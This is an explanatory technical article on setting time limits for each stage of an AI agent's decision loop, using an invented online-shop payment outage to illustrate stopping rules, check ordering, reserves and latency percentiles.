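# Time limits for each stage of an AI agent's decision loop, and what to do when they are exceeded

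## How an agent spends its time between noticing a problem and acting

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as database queries, web searches and server commands. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common design as a loop. The model reasons about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result, and reasons again with that result added to what it has already seen. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work this way. An agent that looks after a live service can use the same loop, but a correct decision may come too late to help.

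Each minute the agent spends gathering evidence leaves one less for making a change and checking that it worked. Time limits on each stage of the loop keep any one stage from using up the time the others need.

In this invented example, an online shop releases new software, and soon afterwards customers' payments start to fail. A monitoring system raises an alert, and the shop will start losing orders 300 seconds later. The agent on duty can try one of two repairs. It can roll back the release, which restores the previous version of the software, or restart the database, which may be the real cause. It also has a safe default, an action that the engineers chose in advance and that runs if no valid decision arrives in time. Here, that action is to pause new orders. Pausing doesn't fix the problem, and the shop misses some sales, but it stops customers from placing orders that the shop would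 then lose.

### The five stages

The work between the alert and a confirmed repair falls into five stages: observation, investigation, reasoning, action and verification.

During observation, the agent collects information that is already available, such as the alert, the current error rate, the time of the last release and the state of the database. These timestamped readings describe the symptoms. During investigation, the agent starts from that description and looks for evidence for and against each possible cause. If payments fail only on servers running the new release, the release is the likely cause; if they also fail on servers running the old version, the database becomes a more likely cause.

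During reasoning, the agent turns the evidence into a decision. A usable decision specifies one action and its details (which version to restore, on which servers) and includes a prediction of what the agent should see if the choice is right. During action, the agent carries out the decision, which changes the system and produces a record of whether the command ran. During verification, the agent compares the changed system with the prediction, because a rollback can finish without error while payments go on failing. If that happens, the agent has new symptoms and starts again with less time.

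Engineers usually count units smaller than a stage. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one model call together with any tool calls that result from it. In its record of 43 developers' everyday use of coding agents, an average request took about nine model calls and eleven tool calls. One stage may take several steps. The model also writes some reasoning at nearly every step, so the "reasoning" stage means only the part where the agent decides what to do.

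Real agents follow this order loosely. Yuan and colleagues sorted tool calls into those that read or explore and those that execute or write, and divided each run into quarters. In several configurations on data-analysis and software-repair tasks, reading made up 60–80% of tool calls in the first quarter and almost none in the last. On general assistant tasks with a lot of web searching, the shares of the two kinds stayed much closer throughout the run. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, found that tool calls moved from understanding to modifying to verifying. The five stages therefore suit repair work like the shop's better than open-ended research, where an agent may keep investigating until it answers.

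### Where the seconds go

Wall-clock time is time as the outside world measures it, as opposed to a count of steps or of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, who also train models to plan within a time budget, write the wall-clock time of a task with N steps as a sum:

total time = Σ generation time(i) + Σ tool time(i), for steps i = 1 to N

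Generation time is how long the model takes to produce its output at step i, and tool time is how long the tool call at that step takes to return. If the agent uses no tools, total tool time is zero, and a token limit works roughly like a time limit.

When an agent uses tools, the number of tokens it writes does not determine how long a run takes. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens at 40 tokens per second and makes ten tool calls one after another. The writing takes 50 seconds. If every call returns in 0.3 seconds, the run takes 53 seconds. If nine calls return in 0.3 seconds and the tenth takes 216 seconds, the run takes almost 269 seconds with the same token count. These delays are the median and 99th percentile of the tool delays that Zhu and colleagues recorded.

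Token counts are also a poor measure of time because generation speed varies. Yuan and colleagues ran increasing numbers of agents at once on the same model server. Each request got about 30 tokens per second with 15 agents but about 10 with 25, because the server ran out of memory for the agents' earlier context and had to process it again. A thousand tokens took 33 seconds with 15 agents and 97 seconds with 25.

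Ma and colleagues base practical advice on the ratio of tool time to generation time. When tools are far slower than the model, the number of possible steps is roughly the available time divided by the tool time per step. With 30-second tools, an agent can take about ten steps in 300 seconds, so it should choose each call carefully. When the model is the slow part, shorter reasoning allows more steps. The ratio often changes between steps and is unknown beforehand, so they argue that agents should track elapsed time.

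Published measurements of how agents divide their time between the model and its tools vary widely. Zhu and colleagues found that tools took about 60% of the time within a request. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a tool share of 54–73% for every model tested, so a time budget there mostly limited how much code the agent could run. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that running experiments took 90% of the time in one application. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that the model took 71–98%. *SPORK* (2026) reports a tool share of 16% on simulated business databases and 37% on web browsing. Much of this variation is probably due to what the tools were doing and how fast the model ran, since reading a file takes milliseconds and a long experiment can take hours. These figures are therefore no substitute for timing the shop's own agent.

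Averages can also mislead, because a few slow cases can take up most of the time. Half of the requests that Zhu and colleagues recorded finished within 38 seconds, but the mean was 4.3 minutes and the slowest 1% took 44 minutes or more. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls and 85% of tool time. Engineers call the delay of the slowest few per cent of cases the tail latency, and often report it as the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of cases stay under. On the web-browsing tasks in *SPORK*, the median tool delay was 1.19 seconds and the 95th percentile was 70 seconds. The more calls a loop makes, the more likely it is to include a very slow one. If calls are independent, a run of twenty has an 18% chance of including at least one from the slowest 1%.

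Some of the time that the sum counts as generation is spent queueing at a busy model server. *Vesta* (2026) uses a standard queueing model to explain why this wait grows so abruptly as load rises. If the server is busy a fraction ρ of the time, the mean wait is ρ/(1−ρ) times the mean time to serve one request. At 50% load that is one service time, at 90% it is nine, and at 95% it is nineteen. *Continuum* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the server may reassign an agent's memory to other requests while the agent waits for a tool. The agent then has to queue again, so its total wait grows with the number of steps.

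Zhu and colleagues found that 92.3% of the time across whole sessions was spent waiting for the human user. That figure includes sessions that developers left open for days, and it falls to 64.3% if each gap is capped at an hour. The individual waits are more useful to the shop. Their median was 1.4 minutes and their 90th percentile was 20.6 minutes. These developers were returning to ordinary work, and an engineer on call should answer faster. Still, a wait of 1.4 minutes would use more than a quarter of the 300 seconds, and one of 20.6 minutes would use them four times over.

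The formula doesn't include start-up time. In *AgentCgroup*, preparing the agent and its isolated environment took 31–48% of the total task time. If the shop's agent starts from nothing when the alert arrives, start-up uses up part of the 300 seconds.

### The vocabulary of time limits

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The moment after which a decision loses some or all of its value |
| Time budget | The share of the time before the deadline that a stage may use |
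| Overrun | A stage using more than its time budget, whether or not the agent misses the deadline |
| Timeout | The event of a clock outside the stage ending the wait for it |
| Slack | Time left over when a stage finishes early |
| Reserve | Time that the designer sets aside in advance for acting, verifying and falling back, and that earlier stages may not use |
| Escalation | Passing a decision to a person, or to a slower and more reliable system |

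Some of these terms are easy to confuse. An agent that overruns in investigation can still act on time if another stage finishes early. A timeout ends the agent's wait but doesn't always stop the work, so a database query can keep running afterward. A reserve is time set aside before the alert, whereas the agent discovers slack as it works.

Older writing on real-time computing uses some of the same words differently. In Florida State University's *Reference Model for Real-Time Systems*, slack means the time remaining to the deadline minus the computing time still needed, which changes while the job runs. The notes also distinguish a relative deadline, which is a length of time, from an absolute deadline, which is a moment on the clock. The shop's 300 seconds are a relative deadline, so if the alert comes at 14:00:00, the absolute deadline is 14:05:00.

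### What a late action is worth

Deadlines differ in how much a late action is worth. Jensen, in *Real-Time for the Real World*, describes this with a time/utility function, U(t), which gives the value of an action that completes at time t. Because U depends on completion time, a rollback that starts 290 seconds after the alert and takes effect at 320 seconds has the value U(320). An ordinary deadline is a special case in which U(t) is 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards.

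An action that misses a firm deadline is worth nothing but does no harm. After a soft deadline, the action's value shrinks but stays above zero. After a hard deadline, lateness does damage and the value turns negative; Torroni (2013), in *Real-Time Operating Systems M*, draws it falling to minus infinity. Authors use these labels differently. Audsley and Burns, in *Real-Time System Scheduling*, use "hard deadline" when the value drops to zero and "safety critical" when it turns negative. They also describe a mixed case with three deadlines, which mark when the value drops below its maximum, when it reaches zero, and when damage begins.

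The shop's 300-second deadline is firm for the orders it loses at that point, since no later rollback can recover them. But a rollback that takes effect at 320 seconds still lets the next customers pay, so the deadline is soft for the business as a whole. A late database restart, however, could do damage if an engineer has by then begun to repair orders by hand.

The curve describes only timing and assumes that the action is the right one. If the database is at fault, even an immediate rollback repairs nothing. Investigation makes the right choice more likely, but the delay reduces what that choice can achieve, so the quickest agent is not necessarily the best one. Jensen similarly notes that "real-time" does not mean "real fast", and that real-time systems work on scales from milliseconds to megaseconds (a megasecond is about twelve days). Torroni adds that a fast system aims for a low average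 response time, while a real-time system has to guarantee the timing of each task. A low average across other incidents does little to help the shop with this one.

### When the world does not wait

Most language-model agents learn in environments that do not change while they reason. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) compares this synchronous setup with a real-time one, giving a short algorithm for each. In the synchronous algorithm, the program gives the model the current state and waits as long as it takes to choose an action. The environment changes only after that. In the real-time algorithm, the environment updates at its own interval, whether or not the model has finished reasoning. At the end of each interval, the program applies the model's action if one is ready and a null action otherwise.

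The two settings differ only in degree, depending on how fast the agent is compared with the world around it. With a long enough interval, the agent always finishes in time, and the real-time algorithm becomes the synchronous one. Schneider and colleagues measure the interval in tokens, which makes sense for their games because no slow outside tool adds time without adding tokens. Tokens would be a bad measure for the shop, where the agent does wait on such tools.

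Wen, Ye and colleagues note in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) that hazards and opportunities appear while an agent is still reasoning, and agents trained only in environments that pause while they reason cope badly with this. Schneider and colleagues call one cause the stale state problem, in which the agent keeps reasoning about a situation that no longer exists. In Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, for example, the agent plans a step into a gap that a car has since filled.

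The error rate that the shop's agent read just after the alert is a stale observation if it may have changed before the agent acts. By then the new release may have reached more servers, or an engineer may have already rolled it back, in which case a second rollback could restore a version that nobody wanted. If the agent is still deciding when the time runs out, the equivalent of the null action is to let payments keep failing. The safe default is to pause new orders instead.

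## Finding the deadline and choosing which checks are worth the delay

### Where a deadline comes from

To find the deadline, a designer works out what will happen if nobody acts, and when. In an automated laboratory, the experiment sets the limit. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) gives the example of a chemical reaction that the laboratory has to stop after 35 seconds. Some work with living cells requires a strict interval between operations. In optical-fibre production, the next step is due at a fixed time, whether or not the model supervising it has finished reasoning.

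The shop's 300 seconds could come from its own software. Suppose when a payment fails, the software holds the order and retries the payment for six minutes before cancelling it. If the monitoring system takes 60 seconds to detect the failures and raise the alert, 300 seconds are left. All figures for the shop are illustrative. If hold times vary, the designer should use the shortest, because many orders will already have been cancelled by the average hold time.

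The clock also has to start when the observation becomes available if the process keeps running while the agent decides. Barazandeh and colleagues timed their models both from that moment and from when the system sent its request to the model. The first measurement includes the time spent preparing the request and waiting to send it. If the shop's alert waits 20 seconds in a queue before the agent reads it, the agent has 280 of its 300 seconds left.

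### When harm grows gradually

In many problems, losses build up gradually instead of arriving all at once. A slow website, for example, drives away a few more customers every minute. The designer then needs to estimate the loss per second of delay, and can often do so from past incidents by comparing sales during an outage with sales at the same hour in other weeks.

The shop has a deadline, and it also loses orders while it waits. Its software holds the orders that customers have already placed, but some new customers see their payment fail and leave. Let one unit of loss be ten orders. If one such customer leaves every two seconds, the shop loses 0.05 units per second, or 15 units over the whole 300 seconds.

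The harm done by each second of delay can change over time. For example, it grows if the faulty release is still spreading to more servers. Let D(t) be the total harm that delay has done by time t. A check that starts at time t and takes s seconds then adds D(t + s) − D(t) of harm. D jumps at a sharp deadline, so the same expression covers both harm that builds up gradually and harm from missing a deadline.

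The jump in loss at the deadline can be smaller than it looks, because the safe default runs when the agent is late. The shop loses only the difference between what the agent's decision would have achieved and what the default achieves. Barazandeh and colleagues point out that an answer that matches the default adds nothing, however fast it arrives.

### The stopping rule

In 1991, Russell and Wefald set out a theory of when to stop thinking, called rational metareasoning. It treats each computation as an action and judges it by its net benefit. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the resulting procedure for a game-playing program: keep doing the computation with the highest expected net benefit until none has a positive value, then make the best move. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that use tools, gather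 evidence and verify results, all of which take time. *MetaCtrl* (2026) uses the rule to define two common failures of reasoning models: overthinking, which is continuing after the net benefit of more reasoning has become negative, and underthinking, which is stopping while it is still positive.

For a single check, the rule is:

net value = L(b) − E[L(b′)] − [D(t + s) − D(t)]

The agent's current belief is b, and L(b) is the expected loss if it takes the best action given that belief. Its belief after the check is b′. The result isn't known in advance, so E averages the loss over the possible results. The last term is the loss caused by the delay. The agent runs the check only if the net value is positive.

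When the alert arrives, the shop's agent estimates an 80% chance that the release is at fault and a 20% chance that the database is. The wrong repair causes an average loss of 100 units, mostly because held orders expire before the agent can try the other repair. If the agent rolls back the release immediately, its expected loss is 20% of 100, or 20 units.

The agent can first spend 10 seconds comparing servers that run the new release with servers that run the old one. Suppose this comparison reveals a database fault half the time, and wrongly points to the database 5% of the time when the release is at fault. An agent that follows the result will choose the wrong repair in 20% × 50% + 80% × 5% = 14% of cases, so the expected loss falls from 20 to 14. A 60-second search of the database's logs then cuts the expected loss to 9, and a 150-second replay of failed payments on a test copy of the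 shop cuts it to 8.

| Check | Duration | Cut in expected loss | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare servers | 10 s | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Search database logs | 60 s | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Replay failed payments | 150 s | 1 | 7.5 | −6.5 |

The agent should compare the servers, search the logs and skip the replay, even though it has time to run it. After the first two checks, 70 seconds have passed and 230 remain, which is enough for the replay. But running it would raise the expected loss plus the cost of delay from 12.5 to 19, almost as bad as the 20 from acting immediately with no checks.

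The designer should also check how far off the estimated loss per second of delay could be before the plan changes. The replay would be worth running only if the loss were less than 0.0067 units per second, about an eighth of the estimate, so skipping it is fairly safe. The log search is worth running at any rate below 0.083, which leaves less room for error. If the rate doubles to 0.10 half a minute after the alert, the delay from the log search loses 5 units and the search only breaks even.

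An agent can rule out some checks without estimating what they might find, because no check can reduce the expected loss by more than the amount that remains. After the log search, 9 units remain. A delay of 180 seconds causes a loss of 9 units, so no further check that takes longer than that is worth running.

### Checks that cannot change the action

A check has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Russell's program ignores a game position when no change in that position's value could change which move looks best. Similarly, the shop's agent can skip finding out which line of the new release is broken, because it would roll back the release whichever line it was. An engineer can look for the line after payments are working.

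A useless check is harder to notice when it changes the agent's confidence but not its choice. Suppose that a test will move the probability that the release is at fault from 80% to either 60% or 100%, with equal chances. Rolling back is the better repair in both cases. The expected loss will be 40 or 0, which averages 20, the same as before the test, so the test gains the shop nothing even if it leaves the agent certain. To catch such checks, the agent can list the action that would follow each possible result. If the action is always the same, it should skip the check.

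This test can go wrong when checks are useful only together. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) explain that the one-step rule evaluates each computation as if it were the last. That works when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, but otherwise the rule stops too early. In their example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to justify leaving a city's people in place, but two may be. In a test of when to stop gathering evidence, their trained policy did 7–36% better than the one-step rule at every penalty per observation for which more than one observation was worthwhile. A designer can get some of this benefit by also evaluating promising pairs of checks as if each pair were a single longer check.

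### Estimating the rule takes time too

To apply the rule exactly, an agent would have to consider every sequence of checks and every possible result of each check. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that this is intractable, although some metareasoning can still be better than none. Russell and Subramanian (1995) make the broader point that no agent can be perfectly rational at every instant in a non-trivial environment, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time.

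Callaway and colleagues included this overhead in the tornado problem. If T is the time available, the number of simulations the manager can run is

n = T / (time to choose a simulation + time to run it), rounded down.

The method needed a few milliseconds to choose a simulation that might take from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Over 24 hours, even a generous time allowance for choosing reduced the number of simulations by at most one, and the manager made better decisions by choosing simulations this way than by spreading them evenly over the cities.

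A language model takes much longer to choose. If the shop's agent writes for 20 seconds about whether to run the 10-second server comparison, the writing loses 1 unit, while the comparison would lose only 0.5. The shop's engineers should do most of the arithmetic before any alert and give the agent a short list of checks with their durations and expected benefits. Callaway and colleagues similarly trained their policy in advance, so only a quick calculation remained when time was short.

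There are other reasons not to leave the whole calculation to the model. In *ROI-Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Tian and colleagues note that language models do not inherently know how much computation a task needs, so they trained models to predict this for each problem and skip those not worth attempting. Under tight token limits, this improved mathematics scores by up to 417% over the strongest comparable method. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models dividing a shared token budget among problems respond only weakly to how many points each is worth. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests one mechanism. If training rewards features of long answers regardless of correctness, the model can still assign value to further writing that no longer improves the answer.

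Not all the evidence supports this. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that explicitly reasoned about how to use its computation beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. But those budgets limited computation, and when an agent is repairing a live shop, the shop also loses sales for each second the agent spends planning.

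### Calibrate-Then-Act

A model may apply the stopping rule well if someone gives it the right numbers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this on three tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can check a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, or commit to a box and end the game. The best policy is to commit when the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. If the most likely box has a 60% chance, for example, the model should check it when γ is 0.9 but commit to it when γ is 0.5. On 100 such problems, the model followed the best policy 23% of the time when the prompt left out the probabilities and 94% when it included them. Its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, against a best possible 0.649. With reasoning switched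 off, it followed the best policy only 20% of the time, even with the probabilities in the prompt.

The other two tasks required estimates. In one, the model could answer a factual question from memory or search for evidence first, at a discount that varied from 0.1 to 0.65. Searching every time rather than never raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but lowered the discounted reward from 0.226 to 0.213. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to when it should search, because it was off by an average of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced this error to 3 points by comparing past statements with past results. When they gave the model the corrected figures, its reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

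In the last task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code and see whether it worked. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, always tested first, even when the penalty for running code was small. Adding probabilities estimated from the file's name made the trained model adapt to the penalties. Its reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268, while accuracy fell from 99.7% to 99.1%.

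The large improvement came only in the box game, where Ding and colleagues could state the exact probabilities. With estimates, rewards rose by 3–5%. The model could weigh costs and probabilities when it had them, but getting good numbers was harder on realistic tasks. The shop's engineers could estimate their numbers from past incidents: how often a failure soon after a release was caused by the release, how often each check pointed to the right cause, and how much each minute of delay cost.

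### Having an answer ready at any moment

An agent may have to act before it has finished its planned checks. An anytime algorithm can return a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it. Such algorithms suit problems where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worthwhile. Dean and Boddy described the idea in 1988, and *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from several anytime algorithms.

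A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. The profile for the shop's investigation is an expected loss of 20 at the start, 14 after 10 seconds, 9 after 70 and 8 after 220. A designer can compare such a profile with the loss caused by delay to find a good stopping point.

Some algorithms can use time well only if they know in advance how much they will have. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) explains that a contract algorithm needs a fixed time allowance before it starts, and that its result may be meaningless if it stops before that time is up. A plan to test every server and then combine the results works like a contract algorithm, because there may be no combined result if it stops halfway.

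An agent can make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly and doubling the time allowance each time. With allowances of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, the runs finish at 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310 seconds. If someone interrupts at 300 seconds, the longest finished run is the 80-second one, so the agent has taken 3.75 times as long as that run alone would have.

This ratio is always below four. With allowances of 1, 2, 4 and so on, the worst time to interrupt is just before a run of length 2^k finishes. Almost 2^(k+1) − 1 units of time have passed by then, and the longest finished run took 2^(k−1) units, so the ratio is just under 4 − 1/2^(k−1). *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) states the same guarantee, that at any time t the algorithm has finished a run of at least t/4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented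 Algorithms* (2025), no other schedule has a better worst-case ratio. The guarantee assumes that the first run finishes before the interruption.

An agent that knows its deadline should avoid this overhead by giving one run all the time available. Doubling is useful when an interruption could come at any time, for instance when an engineer may take over the incident and ask for the agent's best diagnosis.

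A language model's reasoning has features of both anytime and contract algorithms. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models generally gave better answers when interrupted later in their reasoning, as an anytime algorithm does. But some models, when told to stop, went on reasoning inside the answer, which used up time the user thought they had saved. Others, given an update partway through, dropped their reasoning within a few tokens, which accounted for up to 80% of the resulting loss in performance. Telling a model to hurry near the end of its reasoning sometimes made it use more tokens than it would have otherwise. If a hard token limit cuts the model off before it has written any answer, there is no usable result, as with a contract algorithm stopped early.

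More reasoning also stops helping at some point. Barazandeh and colleagues measured how much expected value Claude Haiku 5.5 lost by not choosing the best action in simulated laboratory decisions. The loss fell from 0.268 with no reasoning to 0.057 with low-effort reasoning. Medium and high effort did not detectably reduce it further, and high effort raised the 99th-percentile delay from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds. These figures are a rough performance profile for that model on that task.

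The shop can make its agent interruptible without doubling anything by having it record, after each check, the action it would take if it had to act now. Each check builds on the last instead of starting over, so little work is wasted. If the log search has to stop at 65 seconds, the agent still has the choice it recorded after comparing the servers.

### Which check to run first, and which never to skip

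If the agent may have to stop early, it should start with the check that reduces the expected loss the most per second. Comparing the servers reduces it by 0.6 units per second, searching the logs by 0.083 and replaying payments by 0.0067.

The order of checks matters even without interruptions, because an early result can make later checks unnecessary. In the box game, where every check takes the same time, the best policy is to always check the most likely box. When durations differ, the agent should divide each check's chance of settling the question by its duration and run the check with the highest ratio first. For example, a 10-second check might settle the question 40% of the time and a 60-second check 50% of the time. Running the short check first would then take 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 46 seconds on average, while running the long one first would take 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 65 seconds.

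The combined benefit of two checks is rarely the sum of their separate benefits, since both may provide the same evidence. The 5-unit saving from the log search applies only if the agent has already compared the servers. If a result is surprising, the agent should reconsider the remaining checks instead of following the list. It can also run independent checks at the same time. Running the comparison and the log search together would take 60 seconds instead of 70 and save half a unit, but could add load to a database that may already be failing.

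The designer should make a few checks mandatory instead of leaving them to this arithmetic. Before a rollback, the agent should confirm that it has permission, that its command names the right servers, and that the old version of the software can still read the current database. If an incompatible version could corrupt the shop's records, a loss of 10,000 units, a two-second check that would prevent this is worth the delay whenever the chance of incompatibility is above one in 100,000. But an agent cannot reliably estimate so small a chance during an incident.

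Software outside the model can enforce such checks. In the experiments by Barazandeh and colleagues, the surrounding program ran a model's answer only if it was well formed and named an action available at that point. The designer should subtract the time for mandatory checks from the time available before choosing optional ones. The agent should never treat a missing result as a pass. Engineers can run some of these checks before an incident. If they test compatibility before each release, the agent doesn't have to spend time on that test after an alert.

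### Looking again just before acting

By the time the shop's agent has compared the servers and searched the logs, its first readings are more than a minute old. If there is a 5% chance that an engineer has already rolled back the release, and a second rollback would do 20 units of harm, ignoring the possibility does 1 unit of harm on average. Rereading the current version takes two seconds and does 0.1 units of harm, so the agent should do it.

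Language models are poor at judging when to look something up again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests this ability with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, including property records, stock prices and intensive-care monitors. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the old result could answer if it were still correct.

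Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The waits average three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow-changing ones. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should answer directly or use its tool again. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases on which these judges clearly agreed.

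They then tested 18 models, scoring each on the average of two rates: how often it used the tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. Random guessing scores 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

Most models responded to the timestamps by using tools more often, including when people thought the old result was good enough. They also used tools more in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may use the number of turns to roughly judge how old a result is.

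Simple remedies did little. Stating the elapsed time added at most a few percentage points, and for most models nothing. Reasoning barely helped either, perhaps because the models rarely reasoned about time. In the Qwen3 family, fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces contained a timestamp. A general reminder that time was passing had little or no effect. Detailed examples of when to look again substantially helped two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training five small models on the human judgments produced large gains, which held up in scenarios left out of the training.

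TicToc measures agreement with people, so it doesn't show how often the old information was wrong. Newer models may also do better than those in the study. Even so, the shop doesn't need to rely on the model's sense of time. *ChronoState* (2026) notes that systems using live sensors need a trusted measure of elapsed time to decide whether old data are still valid, because token order is not enough. Ordinary software can attach an expiry time to each reading, perhaps ten seconds for the error rate and no limit for the time of the last release. It can then require a new reading before the agent acts on an expired one. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) describes ContractBench, a benchmark that uses fixed validation code to test whether agents respect such expiry conditions.

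Even a new reading leaves a short gap before the action. The agent can close it by making the command conditional, so that the servers roll back only if they are still running the faulty release.

### Acting first when the agent can undo the action

Sometimes the quickest way to find out whether a repair works is to try it. In the file-reading task in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, for example, a model whose code failed lost some reward but could use the error message and try again. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for an attempt from half to four times the penalty for a test. Running the code first worked well when the penalty for an attempt was small, but testing first worked better when it was large.

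The stopping rule values a check by the losses it prevents, so a check is worth less when mistakes do less harm. Suppose the shop's agent could quickly notice and undo either wrong repair, reducing the loss from a mistake from 100 units to 40. Searching the logs lowers the chance of a mistake from 14% to 9%, so it would now save only 2 units. The agent should skip the search, because the delay would lose 3 units. Comparing the servers would still be worthwhile, since it would save 2.4 units and lose 0.5.

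An action can replace a check in this way only if undoing it restores the earlier state. The shop can usually install the new release again after a mistaken rollback. But restarting the database cuts off payments in progress, and no later command can restore them. The agent also can't recall a message it has sent to customers.

The agent also has to notice the mistake in time to correct it. It needs a measurement that responds quickly to the repair, such as the share of payments that succeed, and enough time to read that measurement, undo the repair and try the other one. In the shop's main case, most of the held orders would expire before the agent could do all this. A mistaken rollback therefore results in a loss of 100 units even though the agent can reverse the rollback, so the log search is still worth the 60 seconds it takes.

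## Dividing the time among the stages

The two checks worth running take 70 of the shop's 300 seconds. The agent also has to read the alert, choose a repair, carry it out and confirm that payments work again, and it needs a reserve of time to pause new orders if the repair fails. The designer measures how long each stage takes, subtracts the reserve from the deadline and divides the rest among the earlier stages. During the incident, the agent recalculates the time left as each stage ends.

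### Measuring each stage

The designer should time each stage from the end of the previous one until it produces something the next stage can use. Investigation therefore includes the checks and the model calls between them, and verification includes the wait for new evidence. If the shop's monitoring system updates the error rate every 10 seconds and the agent needs two normal readings in a row, verification takes at least 10 seconds however fast the model is. Real incidents are rare, so most of the shop's measurements would come from rehearsals on a test copy.

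A few dozen measurements are enough to estimate the median response time, but not how long the slowest calls take. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a study of how to schedule computing tasks for self-driving vehicles, timed 27 live model calls and found a median of 2.8 seconds and a 95th percentile of 4.3 seconds. With so few calls, the 95th percentile depends on the slowest two or three. If the calls are independent, there is also a 76% chance that none of the 27 comes from the slowest 1%. Estimating the 99th percentile requires several hundred measurements.

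The table gives illustrative figures for the shop. The last column counts from the alert.

| Stage | Median | 95th percentile | Time budget | Must end by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 8 s | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Investigation | 75 s | 100 s | 100 s | 120 s |
| Reasoning | 25 s | 50 s | 50 s | 170 s |
| Action | 35 s | 60 s | 60 s | 230 s |
| Verification | 25 s | 40 s | 40 s | 270 s |
| Safe default, if needed | 15 s | 22 s | 30 s | 300 s |

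### Setting aside the reserve

The designer subtracts the reserve first because the agent can't hurry the work it covers. An agent can run fewer checks or write less reasoning, but a rollback takes as long as the servers need. The shop reserves 60 seconds for the action, including the mandatory checks and the last look at the current version, 40 for verification and 30 for the safe default. That leaves

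300 − (60 + 40 + 30) = 170 seconds

for observation, investigation and reasoning. If the alert arrives at 14:00:00, the agent has to start its repair by 14:02:50. It has to know whether the repair worked by 14:04:30, because pausing new orders may take the last 30 seconds. The safe default gets more than its 95th percentile, since nothing else can step in if it is late.

A designer might instead let verification use whatever time is left. Suppose every stage runs at its median speed. The agent finishes its two checks 83 seconds after the alert, has 217 seconds left, and decides to run the 150-second replay of failed payments too. Under the stopping rule it should skip the replay, but it could still run it if it overestimates the benefit. The replay ends at 233 seconds, reasoning at 258 and the rollback at 293. Verification usually takes 25 seconds and pausing orders takes 15, so neither fits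 into the remaining 7. There is an 8% chance that the agent chose the wrong repair, in which case payments keep failing while new orders come in.

With the reserve in place, the same agent at 83 seconds has only 87 seconds before it must act. The replay would take longer than that, so the agent doesn't start it.

The time left over for verification also tends to be shortest when verification matters most, because confusing incidents take longer to investigate and are the ones in which the agent is most likely to have chosen wrongly.

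### Why stage percentiles do not add up

Each of the five stages keeps to its time budget in 95% of runs. If their delays are independent, all five do so in only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of runs. To raise that to 95%, each stage would have to keep to its budget in about 99% of runs. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) multiplies the reliabilities of the steps in a sequence in the same way, because the sequence works only if every step works. The expected delay of a sequence, however, is the sum of its steps' expected delays.

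The stages are probably not fully independent, because a busy model server slows every model call in a run. The share of runs with no overruns would be 95% if the overruns all fell in the same runs, and 75% if no two fell in the same run.

An overrun in one stage doesn't make the whole run late if another stage finishes early. The five 95th percentiles add up to 270 seconds, but all five stages are rarely that slow at once. If the delays are independent and follow bell curves, the designer can estimate the 95th percentile of the total by adding the medians and then combining the gaps between each median and its 95th percentile:

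168 + √(12² + 25² + 25² + 25² + 15²) ≈ 215 seconds

So protecting every stage separately takes 55 seconds more than protecting the run as a whole. The true figure for the whole run is probably above 215 seconds, because real delays have long tails and one cause can slow several stages together. Recording the total time of complete runs and taking the percentile of those totals gives a better estimate.

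When calls run in parallel, finishing some of them early doesn't help, because the agent has to wait for the slowest one. If ten parallel calls are each slow 1% of the time, the group is slow 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, each call could be slow only 0.1% of the time.
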